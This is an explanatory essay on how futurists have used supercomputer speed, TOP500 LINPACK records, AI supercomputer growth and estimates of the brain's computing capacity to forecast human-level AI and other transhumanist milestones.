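# Supercomputer speed as an indicator for forecasting AI and transhumanist milestones

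## Why futurists track supercomputer speed

A supercomputer is one of the fastest computers of its day, usually made up of many linked processors that a government laboratory or research centre runs for heavy scientific calculation. Engineers rank these machines by how many arithmetic operations they complete per second. For several decades, futurists have used the same number to judge how close the world is to human-level artificial intelligence, to running a copy of a human brain on a computer, and to other transhumanist goals. They reason that a brain performs some amount of computation and that computers get faster at a fairly steady rate, so they can estimate when computers will match the brain.

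*How Long Before Superintelligence?*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (1998), is one of the clearest statements of this practice. Bostrom took the fastest supercomputer of December 1997, which performed 1.5 trillion operations per second, and asked how long such machines would need to reach the power of a brain. He then updated the paper with postscripts. In October 1998 he noted that the US Department of Energy had ordered a computer of 10 trillion operations per second for $85 million, and judged this in line with the trend or slightly ahead of it. In August 2000 he asked whether progress was "still on schedule". Hardware seemed to be ahead of schedule, because IBM was planning Blue Gene, a machine for studying how proteins fold, which would exceed a thousand trillion operations per second by about 2005. In October 2005 IBM's Blue Gene/L ran at 260 trillion, about a quarter of the planned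 speed but already above the lower of the paper's two estimates for the brain.

Bostrom wrote much less about software in these updates. He remarked in 2000 that its progress is harder to quantify, and in 2005 that no dramatic breakthrough in general AI seemed to have occurred. By then, supercomputers had passed one of his two hardware thresholds. The apparent lack of a breakthrough does not refute the paper, which had allowed up to a further decade before AI researchers could get a computer as fast as the record holder. In 2008 he added that he had only meant to outline a case, and that he put the chance of superintelligence by 2033 below 50%.

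Other futurists also followed hardware progress. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge (1993), in *Technological Singularity*, based his forecast of greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years on steady improvement in computer hardware. When IBM's Sequoia overtook Japan's K Computer, the futurist website Future Timeline reported the news in *IBM supercomputer becomes the world's fastest* (2012), which compared an hour of Sequoia's work to 320 years of non-stop work by 7 billion people with hand calculators.

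### The milestones

Bostrom (2005) called transhumanism a "loosely defined movement". The Transhumanist FAQ, which Bostrom (2003) wrote for the World Transhumanist Association, defines it more precisely as the view that people can and should use technology to fundamentally improve the human condition, above all by eliminating ageing and enhancing human intellectual, physical and psychological capacities. Transhumanists are interested in technologies from genetic engineering to materials science, but forecasts based on computer speed have mostly concerned a few milestones.

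Human-level AI is a machine that matches the general intellectual performance of a person. Bostrom defines superintelligence as an intellect that far outdoes even the most gifted people at almost everything, including original science, sound judgement and dealing with others. The definition doesn't specify what the intellect runs on, but it excludes companies and the scientific community because, although they can do things no individual can, they are worse than one person at some tasks, such as holding a conversation.

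Whole brain emulation is a computer model that reproduces the causal workings of a particular brain at a chosen level of detail. People also call it mind uploading when the brain is a person's. The FAQ describes one route, in which researchers would scan a brain finely enough to map the connections among its roughly 100 billion neurons, work out how each type of neuron turns incoming signals into outgoing ones, and run the resulting model on a powerful computer.

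Molecular nanotechnology would manufacture complex objects specified down to the atom. Its central device would be the assembler, a molecular-scale robot arm that places molecules one at a time and could build copies of itself. The remaining milestone is a much longer healthy life. Transhumanists expected it to come from medicine that slows ageing or replaces aged cells, from nanomachines that repair cells, or from uploading, since an upload has no body to age.

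### Units and Moore's law

A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on numbers with a fractional part, such as multiplying 3.7 by 0.52, and FLOP/s is the number of these operations a machine does each second. A petaflop is 10^15 FLOP/s and an exaflop is 10^18. A home computer runs at roughly 5 trillion FLOP/s, according to Live Science's *Chinese supercomputer leapfrogs best US machines to be ranked world's fastest*. China's LineShine, the fastest publicly ranked machine in November 2026, reached 2.198 exaflops, according to Tom's Hardware's *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown* (2026). That is about 440,000 times the speed of a home computer.

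Older forecasts use MIPS, millions of instructions per second. An instruction is any elementary step a processor takes, such as comparing two numbers or fetching one from memory, so it is not the same as a FLOP. Forecasters have mostly ignored the difference. Bostrom converts 100 million MIPS directly to 10^14 operations per second and compares that with a supercomputer's rated speed. The error from this conversion is smaller than the uncertainty in the brain estimates, which differ by a factor of a thousand.

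Moore's law is named after Intel co-founder Gordon Moore, who observed in 1965 that the number of components on a chip was doubling every year, and in 1975 predicted a doubling every two years. Bostrom points out that it is unclear what the law claims. People quote doubling times from one to two years, and Moore counted components, whereas forecasters want speed. Bostrom restated the law as exponential growth in the computing power that an inflation-adjusted dollar buys. By 2000 he thought the relevant quantity for predicting when superintelligence would arrive was the computing power $100 million would buy, because designers were achieving gains by linking more processors rather than by making each one much faster. A new supercomputer speed record can therefore come from better chips or simply from a bigger budget.

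### The inference in four steps

1. Measure the speed of the fastest existing machine.
2. Estimate the speed that the milestone needs. For human-level AI this usually means brain-equivalent computing, the operations per second a computer would need to do what a human brain does.
3. Extrapolate the trend in speed until it reaches the required figure, and read off the date.
4. Assume that the capability follows once the hardware exists.

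The first three steps amount to one line of arithmetic. If the fastest machine at time t₀ has speed S, the milestone needs speed R, and speed doubles every T years, then the hardware arrives at

t = t₀ + T × log₂(R/S).

In Bostrom's lower case, S is 1.5 × 10^12 and R is 10^14, so R is about 67 times S, or six doublings. Six doublings take six years if T is one year and nine if T is eighteen months, which is roughly how he gets a range of 2004 to 2008. He doubted that Moore's law had much predictive power beyond about fifteen years.

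The assumption that capability follows hardware has a weak and a strong form, and neither is derived from a formula. In the weak form, fast hardware makes the milestone possible, but somebody still has to write the software. Bostrom argued separately that neuroscience would reveal enough about how brains learn to supply the software within about fifteen years, though he called that figure a wild guess. *A new approach to predicting brain-computer parity*, from the AI forecasting research group AI Impacts, makes the condition explicit by saying what should happen "if" human-level hardware were enough for human-level AI. The roboticist Hans Moravec held the strong form. The abstract of his 1998 paper *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* says that the performance of AI machines improves at the same pace as researchers' access to faster hardware. If he is right, a hardware curve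 is very nearly an AI curve, but if only the weak form is right, the formula predicts only when the necessary hardware will arrive.

### Why speed, of all things

Futurists track supercomputer speed partly because the data are convenient. The TOP500, a ranking of the 500 fastest publicly reported supercomputers, has appeared every June and November since 1993, and TOP500 (2026) published the 68th edition in November 2026. Every edition uses the same benchmark, LINPACK, which times the solution of a very large system of linear equations. Few measurements of technology run so long and so regularly. Software has no comparable record, because there is no agreed unit of how well a program thinks. Chess comes closest, since programs can earn ratings on the same scale as people. Moravec plotted those ratings from the first feeble program of the 1950s to world-champion strength in 1997. Even in chess,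 he credited the rise to a mixture of a handful of good ideas, stored openings and endings, and a ten-million-fold increase in the number of move sequences the machines could explore.

Moravec also gave futurists a reason to think that hardware had been holding AI back. In *The Role of Raw Power in Intelligence* (1976), he compared the PDP-10, a computer then used in AI laboratories, with the human visual system and found the computer about a million times slower. He blamed this gap for the field's disappointing progress. He drew an analogy to flight, where an inventor with a weak engine needs a nearly perfect wing to get off the ground, while an inventor with a strong engine can fly a crude aircraft and then improve it.

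Two decades later he backed this up with a history. From 1960 to 1990, Moravec wrote, general computer power grew a hundred thousandfold while the power available to a typical AI program stayed at about 1 MIPS, which he rated as barely the power of an insect. Computing became cheaper, but laboratories cut their spending on each machine enough to cancel the gains. Moravec (1998), in *Power and Presence*, describes AI laboratories with $10 million machines in the mid-1960s, when American defence funding was lavish after the Soviet launch of Sputnik. They had $1 million machines in the 1970s, $100,000 minicomputers in the early 1980s and $10,000 workstations by the end of that decade. The stagnation ended around 1990, when 1 MIPS cost only $1,000 and there was no need to buy anything cheaper. Power per program then doubled yearly, reaching 500 MIPS by 1998. In those same years, programs began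 to read text and recognise speech, and robots drove across the country.

Chess is a rough control. IBM, Cray and other manufacturers gave chess programmers time on their best machines for the publicity, so computer chess escaped the freeze and kept improving until IBM's Deep Blue beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997.

The history is good evidence that AI researchers had little computing power, and weaker evidence that this is why they made little progress. By Moravec's own account, the first AI centres of the 1950s had the largest computers of the day, and support declined partly because their reasoning and translation programs disappointed. Poor results led to small machines as well as the reverse. Chess rewards searching through enormous numbers of positions, so speed should help more there than in most tasks.

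Moravec's forecast tracks the computing power that $1,000 buys, because he thought humanlike machines would make economic sense once their "brains" cost about that much. He put the largest supercomputers of 1998 within a factor of a hundred of the power of a human mind, but he did not expect anyone to build AI on them. He saw no reason to use a $20 million machine to imitate one person when physicists needed it for simulations. For a forecaster like Moravec, the fastest supercomputer is an early indication of what cheap machines will be able to do later.

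For some milestones, the supercomputer was supposed to be a tool for reaching the goal as well as a gauge of how far off it was. An emulated brain is a simulation, so at any given level of detail it needs a minimum computing speed to keep pace with a living brain. According to the FAQ, an upload running on a computer a thousand times more powerful than a brain would think a thousand times faster. Bostrom also expected powerful molecular modelling software to speed up nanotechnology once a first assembler existed. IBM had intended Blue Gene for studying protein folding, and in 2005 the Blue Brain project set out to simulate a small piece of cortex on an IBM machine.

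### The basic objection

Hardware may be necessary but not sufficient. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI as a field, made this point as soon as Moravec's first essay appeared. In *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec*, McCarthy (1976) saw no guarantee that existing ideas would produce human-level intelligence even with a billion times the processing power of the day, a thousand times more than Moravec wanted. He also thought that the computers of 1976 could already achieve it if programmed well enough. If he was right, brain-equivalent hardware is not even a prerequisite, which counts against the weak form of the inference too. McCarthy did grant that the shortest path to AI might well include Moravec's millionfold increase.

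McCarthy also used arithmetic to dispute Moravec's claim that researchers knew brute-force solutions to most AI problems, which he called "simply false". A slow computer can do whatever a fast one can, given enough time and memory, so if the claim were true, Moravec could immediately show such a solution working on vision, only slowly. Using Moravec's estimates, McCarthy calculated that fully processing one picture of 1,000 by 1,000 points should take 160,000 seconds (under two days), or about nine hours on the newer KL-10. Moravec had already used several times that much computer time.

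Moravec's essay contains a partial answer, which is that more computing power lets researchers run more experiments. A researcher who waits two days for each picture cannot compare many rival schemes. Moravec expected better ideas to come from such comparisons, so slow hardware would delay the ideas too. He later conceded, in *Ripples and Puddles* (2000), that the claim that the hardware is sufficient and the concepts are missing can seem plausible for reasoning, but he called it "preposterous for sensing", because eyes and ears take in megabytes of raw data every second. McCarthy did not change his view. In *Basic Questions*, a later set of answers for the public, he wrote that he thought the computers of thirty years before had been fast enough, if anyone had known how to program them.

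People still have this argument in nearly the same words. In *Reflections on 2025*, the AI researcher Samuel Albanie (2025) defends Moravec's thesis as "The Compute Theory of Everything". He recounts how in 2021 a simple system trained with far more computation beat the specialised vision designs he had spent months on at Oxford. *The compute theory of everything* (2026), a post on the blog New Savanna, quotes him at length and replies that enough computation is necessary but not sufficient, since large language models are a limited architecture. Bostrom had similarly conceded in his FAQ that no amount of speeding up would turn a dog's brain into a human intellect.

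The disagreement can be tested by checking whether new abilities appear where researchers get large machines, and fairly soon after they get them, as Moravec's view implies. If McCarthy is right, computers can pass one speed threshold after another with little gain in ability until somebody has a better idea.

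## What supercomputer rankings measure and what they leave out

Testing Moravec's view against McCarthy's requires knowing how fast the available computers were at each date, and most people take those figures from the TOP500's LINPACK scores. Hans Meuer and Erich Strohmaier settled on this way of ranking machines after two years of trying others. Counting supercomputers was no longer very informative, because by 1990 the label covered everything from small vector processors to systems with hundreds of chips. Strohmaier, Meuer and colleagues (2015), in *The TOP500 List and Progress in High-Performance Computing*, explain that they required measured speeds to keep out estimates for machines that did not run reliably or did not exist. They chose LINPACK largely because it had far more published results than any other test. The other widely used set of benchmarks covered at most 40% of the machines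 they wanted to rank.

### Solving Ax = b

LINPACK has a computer solve n linear equations in n unknowns, written as Ax = b, where A is an n × n table of known coefficients, b is a list of n known totals, and x is the list of unknowns. High-Performance LINPACK (HPL), the version for machines with many processors, fills the table with random numbers and works in 64-bit arithmetic, as Petitet, Whaley and colleagues explain in *HPL* (2018). A 64-bit number carries about sixteen significant digits. The table is dense, meaning hardly any of its coefficients are zero.

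The computer then does roughly what a pupil would do on paper:

1. It finds the equation with the largest coefficient on the first unknown and moves it to the top. This is partial pivoting, and it limits rounding errors because the machine avoids dividing by tiny numbers.
2. It subtracts multiples of the top equation from all the others, so that the first unknown drops out of them.
3. It repeats both steps for the second unknown, the third and so on, until the last equation contains only one unknown.
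4. It solves that equation and works back up, substituting each answer into the equation above.

Mathematicians call the elimination stage LU factorization because the multipliers and the remaining coefficients form two triangular tables, L and U, whose product is A with its rows reordered.

Removing the first unknown changes about n² coefficients. Each change takes one multiplication and one subtraction, so the first round takes about 2n² operations. The next round takes about 2(n − 1)², the one after that about 2(n − 2)², and all the rounds together take about (2/3)n³. Substituting back to find the unknowns adds only a multiple of n², which hardly matters when n is large. The machine's score, which the TOP500 calls Rmax, is this operation count divided by the time the run took.

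The first TOP500 leader, in June 1993, was a Thinking Machines CM-5 at Los Alamos National Laboratory. According to TOP500's *CM-5/1024*, it solved 52,224 equations, which takes about 9.5 × 10^13 operations. Its score was 59.7 gigaflops, or 59.7 billion FLOP/s, so the run must have lasted about 26.5 minutes. Owners may choose the number of equations, and they choose large numbers because small problems leave many processors idle. With 24,064 equations, the CM-5 reached only half its top speed.

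The ranking also lists a theoretical speed, Rpeak, which is what the chips would achieve if every arithmetic unit were busy on every clock cycle. The CM-5 had a theoretical speed of 131 gigaflops and reached 46% of it on LINPACK. LineShine reaches 80%, or 2,198 of 2,736 petaflops. The choice of measure determines which machine ranks first. El Capitan, the American machine that LineShine displaced in June 2026, has a higher theoretical speed of 2,821 petaflops (TOP500, 2026) but reaches only 1,809 on LINPACK.

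A formula supplies the number of operations instead of a count made during the run, so a program whose algorithm needed fewer operations would get credit for work it had not done. TOP500's *The Linpack Benchmark* therefore excludes fast methods of multiplying matrices, such as Strassen's. It also excludes programs that work in lower precision and then refine the answer, or that imitate 64-bit arithmetic with integers. Strohmaier and his co-editors accept that the list therefore contains no information about better algorithms. This suits a forecaster who wants a pure hardware curve, but a method that cut the computation needed for scientific work to a tenth would not affect the ranking.

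### The same machine on other benchmarks

Computers with slow memory can still score well on LINPACK. The table has n² coefficients and the calculation takes (2/3)n³ operations, so each coefficient takes part in about 2n/3 of them, or 35,000 in the CM-5's run. A well-written program can therefore fetch a block of numbers from memory and use them many times before it needs the next block, which many scientific programs can't do.

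HPCG (High-Performance Conjugate Gradients) imitates them. It also solves linear equations, but nearly all of the coefficients are zero, as in a simulation where each point in space affects only its neighbours. The program starts from a guess and improves it in repeated rounds. In each round it fetches all the non-zero coefficients again and performs only a couple of operations with each one, so the processors spend most of their time waiting for data. LineShine holds the HPCG record with 22 petaflops, 1% of its LINPACK score.

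HPL-MxP errs in the other direction. It lets a machine do most of the elimination in lower precision, such as 16 bits per number, and then correct the answer in steps until it is as accurate as a 64-bit solution. The TOP500 rules out this polishing technique for LINPACK. Shorter numbers take up less memory and need less circuitry to multiply, so chips with special low-precision units gain a great deal. LineShine has no such units, and its HPL-MxP score of 7.92 exaflops is only 3.6 times its LINPACK score, according to TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026). The ratio is 9.2 for El Capitan, which therefore easily beats LineShine on HPL-MxP, and 24.4 for SoftBank's CHIE-4, which uses recent Nvidia AI chips.

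Speeds of the four fastest machines, in petaflops:

| Machine | LINPACK | HPCG | HPL-MxP |
|---|---|---|---|
| LineShine (China) | 2,198 | 22.0 | 7,920 |
| El Capitan (US) | 1,809 | 17.4 | 16,700 |
| Frontier (US) | 1,353 | 14.1 | 11,400 |
| Aurora (US) | 1,012 | 5.6 | 11,600 |

The formula for turning speed into a date uses one speed, but LineShine has three, depending on the benchmark, and the highest is 360 times the lowest, a gap of about eight and a half doublings. At the record's recent growth rate, the choice of benchmark alone could move the predicted date by about eighteen years, unless the forecaster estimates the brain's requirement in the same kind of operation that the benchmark measures.

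If the ratio between the benchmarks is steady, they at least show the same growth rate, and the editors of the TOP500 think it is fairly steady. Strohmaier and colleagues compared the LINPACK record with the speed of programs that won the Gordon Bell Prize, awarded each year to an outstanding scientific program on a large computer. From 1993 to 2014, the winners ran at about half the record speed on average. Their speed grew by a factor of 1.85 a year, and the record by a factor of 1.89. The editors concluded that an alternative benchmark would have very little influence on the major trends. However, prize winners are exceptionally well-tuned programs, so the comparison is weaker evidence about the programs most users run.

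Later data are less favourable to the editors. Benhari, Denneulin and colleagues (2024), in *Green HPC*, compared the leaders of several rankings in November 2018 and November 2022. The top LINPACK score rose 7.7 times and the top HPCG score 5.5 times. The Graph500 ranks machines by TEPS, the number of links in a network they can follow each second, and the top score on its main test rose only 3.3 times. The top score on a newer Graph500 test rose twelvefold, but Benhari and colleagues suspect that its first entrants had set it up badly. The comparison covers only four years and a few machines, but the results for Japan's Fugaku fit the same pattern. Fugaku entered the list in 2020 and has fallen to ninth place on LINPACK, yet TOP500's *HPCG* (2026) still ranks it third. LineShine is five times as fast as Fugaku on LINPACK but only 1.4 times as fast on HPCG. For work that depends on moving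 data, the best machines have improved much more slowly than the well-known LINPACK curve suggests.

### The record since 1993

The record speed on the TOP500 list has grown more slowly since 2013. The CM-5 led in June 1993 with 59.7 gigaflops. China's Tianhe-2 led in June 2013 with 33.86 petaflops, according to TOP500's *Highlights* (2013). That is 567,000 times the CM-5's speed, or just over 19 doublings in 20 years, an average of one every 1.05 years. LineShine's 2.198 exaflops in June 2026 is 65 times Tianhe-2's speed, or six doublings in 13 years, an average of one every 2.2 years.

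Annual growth fell from 1.94 times to 1.38 times. At the earlier pace, the leader in June 2026 would have run at about 186 exaflops, some 85 times faster than LineShine. The slowdown hardly depends on LineShine's surprise appearance, because the recent doubling time is 2.3 years with El Capitan as the end point. The Next Platform's *Modest HPC Centers Drive Top500 Supercomputer Rankings This Time Around* (2025) uses a less demanding standard, the "Moore's Law curve", and estimates that the November 2025 leader should have had a theoretical speed of perhaps 8 exaflops, compared with 2.8 for El Capitan, the actual leader.

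Strohmaier and colleagues found the first signs of the slowdown lower down the list. The speed of the 500th machine grew by a factor of 1.91 a year until 2008 and 1.55 a year afterwards. They split machine speed into the speed of each processor and the number of processors, leaving out machines with GPUs or other special chips. Speed per processor grew by a factor of 1.45 a year throughout. The number of processors in a new machine grew by a factor of 1.29 a year until 2008 and only 1.07 a year after that. Multiplied together, these rates give 1.87 before 2008 and 1.55 after it, close to the measured growth of the 500th machine. So the slowdown up to 2015 came from buyers adding processors more slowly.

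Individual cores, the units that carry out instructions, had almost stopped getting faster, so manufacturers were fitting more of them into each processor to compensate. Engineers link this to the end of Dennard scaling, the rule that transistors need less power as they shrink. Once that rule failed, faster and denser chips also ran hotter.

Electricity is probably the main reason machines stopped growing so quickly. Feldman (2017), in *TOP500 Meanderings*, saw no definitive cause for the slowdown, but noted that the largest power draw on the list had risen from about 2 megawatts in 2007 to 17.8 in 2017. A computing centre that reaches the limit of its supply has to construct a larger building, wait for more efficient chips or rent computers elsewhere. Owners were also keeping their machines longer, and the average stay on the list had tripled since 2008.

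The records support this explanation. Tianhe-2 drew 17.8 megawatts and delivered about 1.9 gigaflops per watt, while LineShine draws 42.2 megawatts and delivers 52 gigaflops per watt. Efficiency rose 27-fold and power use 2.4-fold, which together account for the 65-fold rise in speed. Most of the growth since 2013 has therefore come from efficiency. Forecasters who treated the trend from 1993 to 2013 as a law of technology were partly assuming that governments would keep paying for ever larger machines.

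### AI supercomputers

AI companies, unlike governments, kept adding chips. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) presents a dataset of about 500 machines that began operating between 2019 and early 2025. It defines an AI supercomputer as a system on a single campus, with chips suitable for training large AI models and at least 1% of the speed of the leading AI machine of its day. The researchers searched the web automatically for every twelve-day window in the period, used a language model to extract machine names from more than 20,000 web pages, and checked the candidates by hand. They also used company announcements and the TOP500.

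They then fitted trends to the 57 machines that ranked among the world's top ten when they first ran. Speed in 16-bit arithmetic grew by a factor of 2.5 a year, doubling every nine months. Using more chips and using better ones contributed about equally, each by a factor of 1.6 a year. The speed of the leading company machines grew by a factor of 2.7 a year, and that of the leading government and university machines by 1.9. Companies' share of the total speed in the dataset rose from about 40% in 2019 to about 80% in 2025.

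The leading supercomputer in March 2025 was Colossus, owned by Elon Musk's company xAI. It had 200,000 chips, cost an estimated $7 billion and needed about 300 megawatts of power. El Capitan, the largest known publicly owned machine, cost $600 million and had 22% of Colossus's speed. Colossus was also more than 50 times as fast as Summit, the US government machine that led in 2019. The paper's table lists Summit at 3.46 × 10^18 FLOP/s, but a footnote mistakenly gives 3.5 × 10^19, which would make the ratio less than six.

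Pilz and colleagues contrast their growth rate of 2.5 times a year with a rate of 1.45 for the fastest TOP500 machine between 1994 and 2023. The leader in June 1994, an Intel machine at Sandia National Laboratories, ran at 143.4 gigaflops (TOP500, 1994), and Frontier led in 2023 with 1,194 petaflops. The 1.45 figure can't be right, because it would have produced a leader of about 7 petaflops in 2023. The true rate is 1.73 times a year, or a doubling every 1.26 years.

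The mistake comes from the paper by Benhari and colleagues, which reports a doubling time of 1.87 years. Their table of four-year increases for the top machine implies a doubling time of 1.4 years from 2010 to 2022. They probably reported the time the record takes to grow by a factor of e, about 2.72, as the doubling time. Growth by a factor of e takes 1.82 years based on the list entries, which is close to their figure. The comparison with AI machines still holds after the correction, because the TOP500 record has grown by a factor of only 1.38 a year since 2013.

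Pilz and colleagues say that AI machines pulled ahead because AI chips improved faster than ordinary processors and investment in AI grew faster than government budgets. Their energy figures suggest that investment mattered more. The leading AI machines became 1.34 times more efficient each year, barely above the 1.31 that Pilz and colleagues calculate for the most efficient machines on the TOP500. The AI machines' power use doubled every year, while that of the TOP500's leader rose by about 7% a year between Tianhe-2 and LineShine.

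The researchers estimate that the dataset covers only 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputing capacity, with coverage of 43% for Meta, 10% for Amazon and zero for Apple. The growth rate is more reliable than this coverage suggests, because it depends only on the largest machines, and the dataset includes about half of the systems behind the 25 largest known training runs. Starting in 2019 may somewhat overstate growth, because several machines from 2017 and 2018 lie well above the trend line. The shift towards companies is probably even larger than the data show, because governments are more open about their computers than companies are.

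### Why the TOP500 misses them

Entry to the TOP500 is voluntary, and AI companies have little reason to enter. Pilz and colleagues point out that a LINPACK run occupies a machine and engineers that could otherwise be training or serving AI models. Companies sometimes publish articles about their computers, but they tend to be vague about how many they have and how large the biggest ones are, to avoid informing competitors. According to Benhari and colleagues, the list was fairly complete in its early days but has become much less so over the past decade, mainly because the largest cloud companies leave out most of their systems.

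Some public institutions also stay off the list, including China's national laboratories and the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois, according to The Next Platform. Pilz and colleagues say that Chinese owners stopped submitting machines in 2022, presumably to avoid attention and American sanctions. LineShine is an exception, and its entry in June 2026 shows how suddenly the record can change when an owner takes part. TOP500 reports that no other big Chinese system has followed it. *Analysis of the carbon footprint of HPC* (Benhari, Denneulin and colleagues, 2025) notes that owners test their own machines with almost no independent checks, so the TOP500 ranking depends on what owners choose to report.

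Even if every supercomputer were entered, the TOP500 would not be a ranking of AI machines, because LINPACK requires 64-bit arithmetic. AI developers trained their models mostly with 32-bit numbers until the 2010s, moved to 16 bits late in that decade and are now moving to 8. For a long time, a LINPACK score was still a fair guide to a machine's usefulness for AI, because a chip that was fast at one precision was fast at the others. Then chip designers added tensor cores, circuits that multiply tables of low-precision numbers very quickly, and a chip's 64-bit speed was no longer a good guide to its low-precision speed.

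Pilz and colleagues illustrate this with Fugaku, a Japanese supercomputer, and Eagle, a machine in Microsoft's cloud. Fugaku reaches 442 petaflops on LINPACK and Eagle reaches 561. But Eagle has Nvidia H100 chips and Fugaku has no GPUs, so Eagle's theoretical speed in 8-bit arithmetic is 29 exaflops, compared with 4.3 for Fugaku. Eagle is therefore 27% faster than Fugaku in the TOP500 but closer to seven times as fast for training AI models.

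### The November 2026 list and the AI data centres

The latest list has changed little. Only 27 of its 500 machines are new, which TOP500 calls the lowest number ever "by a wide margin", and the top ten is the same as in June. The November 2025 list had 45 new machines, already low compared with about 190 in a typical edition before 2012. According to Tom's Hardware, the total speed of all 500 machines rose by 4.4% in six months to 19.57 exaflops, or about 9% a year. At the growth rate that Strohmaier and colleagues measured before 2008, it would have risen 38% in that time.

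ITPro's *The AI data center boom is sapping the strength of the Top500* (2026) attributes the lull to a hardware shortage, because AI companies are buying up memory and the best chips. It quotes the TOP500's organisers as saying that growth has shifted to "AI factories", the giant clusters of the big cloud companies. Some of the lull may be temporary, since national laboratories replace their largest machines in waves and the US Department of Energy is paying for nine new ones over the next few years. But the lull also follows thirteen years of slower growth, without which a lull in one list would not prove much.

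The research group Epoch AI keeps the best public count of AI companies' computing power. Its unit is the H100-equivalent, the performance of one Nvidia H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* divides the number of 8-bit operations per second in a chip's specification by the H100's figure, then multiplies the result by the number of chips delivered. A million of Google's TPUv7 chips, each about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

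News coverage of the November list repeated Epoch AI's figure of more than 15 million H100-equivalents worldwide. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) dates that old figure to 8 January. Epoch AI also estimates that manufacturers had sold about 20 million by the end of 2025, of which about 16 million were running. In November 2026, according to ITPro, the group counted 15.8 million in just the 96 large data centres it tracks, so the world total must now be well above that.

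The gap between 15.8 million H100-equivalents and the TOP500's combined 19.57 exaflops depends on the type of arithmetic and on whether speeds are theoretical or measured. An H100 has a theoretical speed of about 990 teraflops (trillion FLOP/s) in 16-bit arithmetic, so 15.8 million would reach about 15,600 exaflops, 800 times the TOP500's total. In 8-bit arithmetic, where the chip is about twice as fast, the ratio would be 1,600. Both ratios compare a theoretical speed on short numbers with a measured speed on longer ones. In machines on the TOP500, each H100 delivers 36 to 43 teraflops on LINPACK, according to the supercomputing specialist Glenn Lockwood. At that rate, 15.8 million would reach roughly 570 to 680 exaflops, about 30 times the list's total.

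Thirty is the fairer ratio, but it is still rough because many of the chips in Epoch AI's count are not H100s and have different ratios of 64-bit to 8-bit speed. Reported speed depends heavily on the number format. Tom's Hardware's *AMD grabs over 40% of new TOP500 list for supercomputers* (2026) lists Lux, a new American government machine with AMD chips, at 317 petaflops at 64 bits, 20 exaflops at 8 bits and 40 exaflops at 4 bits. An AI company can thus report twice the speed from the same hardware by halving the length of its numbers. Pilz and colleagues used 16-bit arithmetic throughout to avoid counting such changes as growth in hardware.

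Comparing systems in H100-equivalents avoids some of these problems. El Capitan, with 22% of Colossus's speed, comes to about 44,000. SpaceX's Colossus 2 and OpenAI's Stargate Abilene, the two largest sites in Epoch AI's count for November 2026, total 2.12 million, as much as 48 El Capitans, so at least one of them exceeds a million. When Pilz and colleagues extrapolated their trend in 2025, they did not expect a leading machine of that size until June 2027. A site may contain several separate clusters, so the trend for single machines has not necessarily sped up, but the growth of company data centres is clearly not slowing along with that of the TOP500.

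Epoch AI's figures also have weaknesses. The researchers work from financial reports, press coverage and analysts' estimates, and most of their 90% ranges extend by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction. They also count chips' theoretical performance, whereas TOP500 scores come from completed runs. But an error of a factor of 1.5 is small next to the differences in growth. According to Epoch AI, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, in a rapidly expanding market. Epoch AI also estimates, from OpenAI's reports of its power use, that the computing available to the company rose from about 103,000 H100-equivalents in 2023 to 1.7 million in 2025, a 17-fold increase. Over the same two years, the TOP500 record rose from Frontier's 1.194 exaflops to El Capitan's 1.809.

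## Estimates of the brain's computing capacity

To predict a date from machine speed, a forecaster also needs R, the speed at which a computer could do what a brain does. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS* lists published estimates of R from 10^12 to 10^28 FLOP/s. This range spans 53 doublings, compared with eight and a half between benchmarks.

Nobody can measure R directly, because neurons don't do arithmetic on stored numbers. Researchers have to translate what neurons do into FLOPs, and *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) describes two very different ways to do this. One is to count one FLOP each time a neuron or connection could fire. The other is to estimate the FLOP/s needed to model the cells accurately, including the timing of signals and the surrounding chemistry.

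People also make these estimates for different purposes. Joseph Carlsmith, who studied the question for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, illustrates the difficulty in *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain* (2020) with the example of building a brick bridge when the only bridge you know is made of steel. You can work out how many bricks would do the job of that much steel, and that many will be enough, though a better design might need far fewer. But there is no clear answer to how many bricks the steel bridge is "equivalent" to. Similarly, an estimate from the brain can show that a given speed is enough, with the right software, without showing that it is necessary.

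### Scaling up from the retina

Moravec started from a part of the nervous system whose job he thought engineers had already reproduced. The retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, has about 100 million neurons and sends its output to the brain along a million nerve fibres. Moravec assumed that each fibre reports edges or motion in its own patch of the image, about ten times a second. Robot vision programs needed about 100 instructions for each such detection, so matching the retina takes

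10^6 detections × 100 instructions × 10 per second = 10^9 instructions per second, or 1,000 MIPS.

The brain, at 1,500 cubic centimetres, is about 100,000 times as large as the retina. Multiplying the estimate of 1,000 MIPS for the retina by 100,000 gives 100 million MIPS for the brain, or 10^14 operations per second.

The multiplier is uncertain because it depends on how the brain and retina are compared. Moravec compared their volumes, but by his own figures the brain has 1,000 times as many neurons as the retina, and scaling by neurons would cut his estimate to 10^12. Carlsmith considered scaling by mass, volume, neurons, synapses and energy use, and got multipliers from 10^3 to 10^6. Multiplying Moravec's figure for the retina by these gives a range of 10^12 to 10^15 for the brain.

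Moravec probably also underestimated how much the retina itself computes. Besides detecting edges and motion, it can anticipate where a moving object is going, signal that an expected stimulus is missing, and adapt to different lighting. Researchers have since trained neural networks to predict the firing of the retina's output cells, and Carlsmith estimates that such a network would need 10^13 to 10^14 FLOP/s to cover a whole retina. That is at least 10,000 times Moravec's figure and implies 10^16 to 10^20 FLOP/s for the brain. Carlsmith puts little weight on these numbers because they depend heavily on image size and on how the networks would scale to a million output cells. The networks may also do far more arithmetic than the task requires.

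Even an exact figure for the retina's computing capacity would help estimate the brain's only if the retina is representative of the brain. Bostrom argued that it is, or that scaling up from it gives an overestimate. Evolution has had a long time to optimise low-level tasks such as edge detection, so he expected the retina to be more efficient than the cortex, the outer layer of the brain that handles most higher thought. If so, an efficient program could replace the cortex with less computing per neuron than it would need for the retina. Carlsmith points out that the retina is also more specialised than the rest of the brain, changes less with experience and has to fit inside an eye.

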